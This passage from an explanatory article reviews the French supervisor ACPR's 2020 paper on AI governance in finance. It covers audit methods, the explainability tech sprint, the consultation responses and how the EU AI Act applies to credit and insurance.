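The ECB also wants the depth of an explanation to depend on who will use it, which is the idea behind the ACPR's four explanation levels. The consultancy Management Solutions says in its technical note *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* that the ECB kept its expectations on machine learning when it updated the guide in 2026.

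### Outsourcing and security

Dupont and colleagues want a firm to analyse the risks before it outsources any part of a model's design, hosting or operation, especially whether it could take the work back. Even a large bank with the right skills may be unable to take over a system because those skills are scattered across departments. Buying a finished model without the earlier stages of its development is particularly risky, because the bank can't rebuild it. The firm should therefore secure access to the source code and the models, and guarantee the supervisor the same access for audits.

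Respondents gave examples of what can go wrong when banks outsource AI. A supplier might train its own product on a bank's data and then sell it to competitors. A bank might recover the code and data but lack the knowledge to update the model. Cloud providers of ready-made machine-learning services may change versions without warning, leaving the bank unable to reproduce an earlier decision. A right to see the code would not solve this problem unless the provider also kept the old versions. One respondent saw advantages in outsourcing, since specialised suppliers may invest more in research and attract better scientists.

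Dupont and colleagues also want firms to include attacks on models in their security checks. Respondents worried most about tampering with training data and about inputs designed to mislead a model, but thought both unlikely as long as outsiders had no access to the systems. One of their examples, about information leaks, was a credit model whose most important variable had become the number of small cash withdrawals a customer had recently made. The local regulator insisted the bank keep this secret, because applicants who knew the thresholds could have changed their behaviour to get a loan.

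### The two-part audit

Dupont and colleagues propose a two-part audit that both internal auditors and supervisors could use. In the analytical part, auditors examine the documentation, source code and data. In the empirical part, they treat the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and studying its outputs.

The balance between analysis and empirical testing depends on the explanation level the firm has set for the model. At level 3 or 4, auditors should analyse the code and the model itself. At level 1 or 2, they can rely on empirical tests, but should first check that the level is high enough for the risks involved. Without that check, a firm could avoid close examination by setting a low level.

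Respondents had no standard form of documentation for the analytical part. Many had developed their own, which generally covered the modelling assumptions, the data and variables, the reasons for choosing one model over others, and the test results. One respondent said that outside auditors should receive everything they need to rerun the model.

The empirical part can draw on three methods. One is post-modelling explanations, such as SHAP values, which show which inputs drove a prediction. Firms in the workshops already used these in their own validation, so Dupont and colleagues see no reason to deny them to auditors. However, common explanation methods can give false reassurance about a model.

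A benchmark dataset is a set of test cases that the auditor prepares, using real data, artificial data or a mixture. A supervisor could, for instance, send several banks the same 1,000 invented payments, 50 of them with misspelt names from a sanctions list, and count how many of the 50 each bank's model misses. This works because the supervisor already knows which payments the models should catch. Invented loan applicants never actually repay or default, so a test using them can show whether a model treats similar people alike but not whether its predictions are accurate.

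Several respondents accepted benchmark datasets for internal audits but objected to a supervisor using them. They thought a bank's own held-back test data was more relevant than artificial cases. They also considered it unfair to test a model on richer data than the bank has, because they thought the test should be whether the bank has made the best use of its own data. This objection is strong if the supervisor wants to grade the bank's modelling, but weaker if it wants to know how many suspicious payments the bank misses. Benchmark datasets are also hard to use in practice because firms store data in different formats and attach different meanings to the same fields. Their monitoring models also produce different outputs, with some giving a numerical score and others sorting transactions into low, medium and high risk.

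### Would a supervisor's challenger model prove anything?

In the third empirical method, the auditor builds a challenger model and compares its results with those of the firm's model. Dupont and colleagues call this ambitious and admit that it hardly fits the ACPR's current audits, which check a firm's existing model against the rules. They note that tens of employees typically need several years to build a bank's credit model, even though it covers only the bank's own data.

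One respondent said a model usually takes several months to develop, and thought an auditor's quicker challenger model was unlikely to outperform the firm's, especially if the auditor lacked the firm's data. If the challenger does worse, the supervisor learns almost nothing, because even a mediocre bank model can beat one built in a hurry. If it does better, the supervisor still has to find out whether the reason is better modelling or better data. Another respondent asked whether a supervisor whose challenger found new suspicious transactions would have to explain its own model to prove them valid. It probably would, since the bank could otherwise dispute the findings.

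Running the comparison is also difficult. Respondents knew of no standard tool for testing a model outside the environment where a firm built it, and a bank's live servers often have little spare capacity for an auditor's experiments.

These objections apply mainly when a challenger is used to test which model predicts best, but it can also serve more modest purposes. If a simple model built on the bank's own data performs as well as the bank's complex one, the complexity is hard to justify. The auditor can also examine by hand the cases where the two models disagree. Both uses require the bank's data and plenty of time, so the bank's own validators are better placed to do the work. The ECB similarly says they should assess whether a model's complexity is justified and how well its results compare with those of other possible approaches.

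### What has the ACPR built since 2020?

Dupont and colleagues wanted the supervisor to invest in tools, data and training. The tools would include software for building challenger models that could handle each firm's data format. Benchmark datasets for testing the industry's models would come from public sources, regulatory returns and earlier inspections. Staff would need training in data science above all.

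In its review of July 2024, four years after the paper, the ACPR (2024) wrote that it would need to acquire suitable skills and develop a dedicated method for auditing AI systems, partly to prepare for its expected role under the EU's AI Act. This work was unfinished on 1 July 2026, when the ACPR's slides for an industry meeting, *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), included adapting its tools and methods in a list of things to do. The ACPR also stated in the slides that existing financial rules already gave it powers over AI systems, but that it did not yet use them in practice.

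The method is meant to cover performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cybersecurity and privacy. The ACPR plans to develop it with outside help, including from other supervisors, the computer science institute Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and the state digital specialist team PEReN. Sharing the technical work should make the tools more affordable.

The ACPR's published work has advanced furthest on fairness. After workshops with volunteer firms in 2025, it issued its July 2026 discussion paper, which includes guidance on choosing which groups to compare and which measure to use. The ACPR sets no universal threshold for bias. It advises firms to calculate confidence intervals and the smallest difference they could detect with their data, since a test on a small group can easily miss a real gap.

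An example in the slides shows that a model's predictions can differ by gender even when gender is not an input, so auditors need empirical tests as well as a list of inputs. In a set of car insurance data, 8.94% of men and 8.20% of women had reported a claim. A logistic regression predicted claims without using gender. With only two other variables, its predictions for men and women differed markedly, and with ten it almost reconstructed the gender variable.

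The ACPR held a "tech sprint" on explainability in 2021. It concluded from this and other work that people too often treat explainability as purely technical and forget who the explanation is for, and that explanations can mislead their readers. It planned workshops with individual firms on models already in use, starting in summer 2026, and a discussion paper in late 2026 or early 2027.

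## How did the consultation go, and what became of the proposals?

The ACPR published 23 consultation questions alongside the paper, and Dupont and colleagues asked for answers before 4 September 2020. *ACPR consultation*, a notice from the financial start-up trade association France FinTech, gives the closing date as 11 September. The ACPR may have allowed an extra week, but it does not seem to have announced an extension.

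The ACPR received 26 written replies from banks, technology suppliers, consulting firms, trade associations and academic institutes, and held about ten telephone interviews. The written replies averaged 18 pages, and nearly all covered every question. The ACPR's first AI consultation had drawn 36 replies. Dupont attributed the low number this time mainly to the breadth of the questions, and concluded that the ACPR should have made it clearer that partial answers were useful. Some organisations did not reply because they had no objections to the principles, and some trade associations could not merge their members' views into a single reply.

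If some firms stayed silent because they agreed, the replies overstate the opposition. The replies come from organisations with the time and motive to write 18 pages, and Dupont's list of respondents includes no consumer groups. Dupont attributes views to "several" or "many" respondents without giving counts, and a trade association representing dozens of firms may count as one respondent. The analysis is therefore more useful as a collection of arguments than as a survey of opinion.

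### What respondents used

Most respondents had enough in-house expertise to build the AI they needed, although some subsidiaries had less than others. Large groups often let subsidiaries design their own models but tended to centralise validation.

Many of the reported uses involved language processing, such as customer chatbots and software that reads incoming emails. The paper had focused on critical business processes, where such software was less common, and Dupont promised that the ACPR would include it in future studies. The four explanation levels suit these uses poorly. Several respondents saw limited use in explaining a language model's output, and firms checked the results instead.

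Respondents mostly used four methods to explain models after training: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies) and surrogate models (simpler models that learn to imitate the original). Several respondents doubted that LIME was reliable except on simple models. Nobody used methods that train a model to produce its own explanations, so in practice respondents could reach explanation level 2 only by simplifying a more technical explanation.

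Firms also used these methods less in live systems than the list suggests. One trade association reported that its members used them mainly while building models, and mostly to understand customers.

One respondent warned that people are too easily persuaded by explanations. The most convincing ones tell a story, even if they leave things out or misrepresent the model. If a model refuses a loan because of a dozen small factors, an explanation that cites one missed payment is easier to believe than a list of all twelve, but less accurate. Dupont noted that little research had been done on how explanations work for real users, as opposed to computer scientists.

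A respondent from the insurance sector said that an accurate technical explanation is often useless to a policyholder and may even conflict with the insurer's duty to give suitable advice. This respondent preferred explanations based on events in the customer's life. These are easier to understand, but an insurer would still have to check that the event had influenced the model.

### What rules did they want?

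Many respondents gave their views on regulation in general, though the ACPR had not asked for them. Many wanted a harmonised European framework that would put all competitors on an equal footing. Some added that payment intermediaries, which face lighter rules than banks, should meet the same requirements when they use AI.

Several respondents argued for technology-neutral rules, which apply to an activity whatever tools a firm uses. An online investment adviser, for example, has to follow the EU's investment rules whether or not its recommendations come from AI. On this view, using AI should not by itself oblige a firm to explain more. Insurers considered existing insurance law sufficient, but wanted help applying it to AI.

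Another respondent wanted regulators to judge results and prescribe fewer methods, arguing that developers had found most successful algorithms by trial and error. Judging results works best where failures become visible, as when borrowers default. Missed money laundering mostly stays hidden, so a supervisor also has to examine how a firm detects it.

When a bank detects money laundering, society receives much of the benefit, but the bank pays for the software. One respondent therefore thought the ACPR should encourage the use of AI for this where it is clearly better than existing systems, and stay neutral where the gains are modest.

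Dupont presented all these suggestions as market feedback, not as the ACPR's positions. The feedback on challenger models included the question of whether a supervisor must be able to explain its own AI. The analysis doesn't answer this question, which has since become practical. Denis Beau, the ACPR's designated chairman, writes in *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (2025) that the ACPR now uses a tool called LUCIA during inspections to assess banks' AML-CFT models on large volumes of transactions. He also reports that the ACPR's experiments with large language models showed a need for traceable results and explainable reasoning.

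### Did the ACPR ever issue a final version?

The ACPR does not appear to have turned the paper into a final or binding text. Beau describes the ACPR's earlier publications as "avenues for consideration" and writes that it still has to develop a comprehensive policy, partly to clarify what it expects from firms. *Forum Fintech 2021*, a set of ACPR slides for an industry event, had already listed the paper and its consultation under past work.

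The ACPR did continue to work on explainability. In June and July 2021 it held a "tech sprint", a short competition in which teams tried to explain credit models they could not look inside. Dupont (2022) reprinted the 2020 paper's four explanation levels in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*, and wrote that the event followed from that paper.

The lenders BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Credit worked with the ACPR for about six months to build nine models that predict which personal loans will go wrong. They trained the models on real data and grouped them into four "black boxes". Participants could send a model the details of invented or anonymised borrowers and receive its predictions, but could not see the model or its training data.

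| Black box | Input variables | Models inside |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Boosted trees; a neural network; a combination of boosted trees and a random forest |
| B | 63 | A combination of logistic regressions; two random forests with different training data |
| C | 322 | A random forest |
| D | 8 | A boosted-tree model; a combination of three such models |

The models in box D predicted whether a person would appear in a Banque de France register of credit risks, and the others estimated the probability of default. The teams did not have to judge whether the models were accurate or their decisions justified. They could assess fairness as a bonus task, but few did.

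Twelve teams entered the session for professionals, and students had their own session a week later. Each team had one day to work on the models and five minutes the next day to present its findings. The ACPR (2021) announced three winners among the professionals: Quantmetry-Stellantis, Zelros, and BourbakIA, a team of data scientists from several companies.

Dupont judged from nine models that the number of inputs affected the difficulty of explaining a model from outside more than the type of algorithm did. A random forest could be as hard to explain as a more elaborate combination of models. This was not a measured result, but it fits the 2020 paper's warning against assuming that some algorithms are always simple.

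The exercise with the two random forests in box B was closer to an audit. The lender had trained one of them on extra examples of borrowers who defaulted without any earlier banking incident, such as a missed repayment, which made incidents less important in that model's predictions. The teams could have detected this difference, but it might also have come from a difference in the models' structure, and no team found the cause in the time available. Teams also noticed that one model's predicted risk stopped rising for loans longer than ten years. They suspected that the training data contained few such loans but could not prove it.

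An auditor with the training data could have settled both questions by counting cases. The results therefore support the 2020 paper's proposal to combine outside tests with an examination of the code and data. The evidence is weaker because the teams had only a day, much less time than a real audit takes.

### Do explanations help customers?

The participants disagreed about what to tell a borrower. Some teams preferred to cite factors that the customer could change, such as the size of the loan. Others argued that a lender should disclose the role of age in a refusal even though the customer cannot change it. Knowing the changeable factors helps a customer who wants to apply again, but an explanation limited to them could hide discrimination from a customer who wants to challenge the decision.

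Teams also tried to make explanations shorter. Dupont cites the usual advice to show at most three to five groups of ideas at once, and never more than seven. Some teams therefore grouped related inputs, such as income and monthly repayments, while others described typical borrowers. Both techniques lose detail, and a borrower who resembles none of the typical cases may get an explanation that does not apply.

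The jury consisted of executives from the ACPR and the Banque de France, so the competition showed what experts found convincing, not what borrowers understood. In the 2022 report, Dupont announced a review of research on how people receive explanations and an experiment with robo-advisers (programs that recommend investments) for life insurance. This work could address the gap. Such an experiment needs to measure whether people make better decisions, because measuring only whether they like the explanation cannot detect the problem that the consultation respondent had described.

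### How does the EU AI Act treat credit and insurance?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a product-safety law that covers all sectors and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Beau writes that in finance it mainly concerns two uses: assessing the creditworthiness of people applying for loans, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

Most of the systems in the ACPR's workshops fall outside the high-risk categories. The household-equipment credit model would be covered, because it scores individual borrowers. Beau lists business lending, AML-CFT and home insurance among the areas not covered, which excludes the same bank's business-loan models, both systems for detecting suspicious payments, and the prefilled insurance quotes. The ACPR still has to supervise these under financial law. In his speech *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision*,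 Beau (2025) cited an ACPR survey in which nearly all French banks and insurers said they used AI, so systems outside the high-risk categories are likely to make up most of the ACPR's work on AI.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, including for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems, which includes those that control access to essential services. As of December 2026, lenders and insurers therefore have about a year left to prepare. Meanwhile, a refused borrower can rely on the GDPR's right to an explanation.

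The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The law also changes the rules on testing for bias. In 2020, respondents said they could not test for characteristics on which the GDPR restricts the use of data. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias in exceptional cases, and the amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and to the firms that use them. A car insurer could therefore use the data even though its pricing model is not high-risk, but only where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards.

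France has been slow to decide who will enforce the Act. In a government plan dated 9 September 2025, the economy ministry's consumer-protection and enterprise directorates gave the ACPR responsibility for enforcing it in financial services provided by financial institutions, subject to Parliament's approval (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). The government then removed the provisions on designating authorities from the bill it sent to Parliament. In early 2026, more than five months after the EU's deadline, France had still not formally designated any authority, according to the legal briefing *EU AI Act Implementation*. No designation appears to have followed, so the ACPR has been preparing for a role it does not yet formally hold.

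### Which ideas of 2020 survive?

Beau cites the 2020 paper and lists its four principles in a footnote. Performance and explainability remain part of the ACPR's planned audit method. Beau treats fairness, which the 2020 paper placed under data management, as a major question in its own right. Beau also repeats the argument that removing protected variables from a model does not guarantee fair results.

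Beau's article keeps, almost unchanged, the idea that different people need different explanations. Beau distinguishes staff who use a model, controllers and auditors who check it, and customers. Staff need to understand the model well enough to avoid both general mistrust and blind trust, while controllers, and especially auditors, need more technical detail. Beau leaves out the four-level scale. Beau is also more generous to customers, saying they must have a right to an explanation of the decision or offer they receive, whereas the 2020 table gave a customer with an insurance payout only a level 1 explanation.

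The Tech Sprint report and Beau's article both cite the paper, so its influence on the ACPR's own later work is well documented. There is no comparable evidence that it influenced the AI Act. The ACPR hoped that its Tech Sprint would contribute to future regulation, and the Act's requirements resemble the paper's principles. But Beau writes that the Act's requirements also closely resemble existing financial rules, on which the paper drew, so the two texts could be similar without one having influenced the other. The ECB's expectation that explanations should suit their readers could also have arisen independently of the paper.

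The ACPR appears to have chosen credit scoring independently of the Act. It was already preparing its Tech Sprint on consumer credit when the European Commission published its proposal for the Act in April 2021, with credit scoring as the only high-risk use in finance. Dupont wrote that the proposal made the topic more relevant, and that the ACPR had chosen it for reasons including financial stability and access to credit. The proposal also had a four-level scale, but it ranked uses of AI by risk rather than dealing with explanations.

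The respondents of 2020 got part of what they asked for. The Act is a common European framework, but it is specific to AI, whereas many firms preferred a technology-neutral approach. The insurers' claim that existing law was sufficient has gained some support. Beau cites an opinion by the European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, which found that insurance rules already impose nearly the same obligations as the Act. He also admits that oversight of AI in finance is not yet very comprehensive in practice, so adequate rules have not ensured that supervisors check the models.
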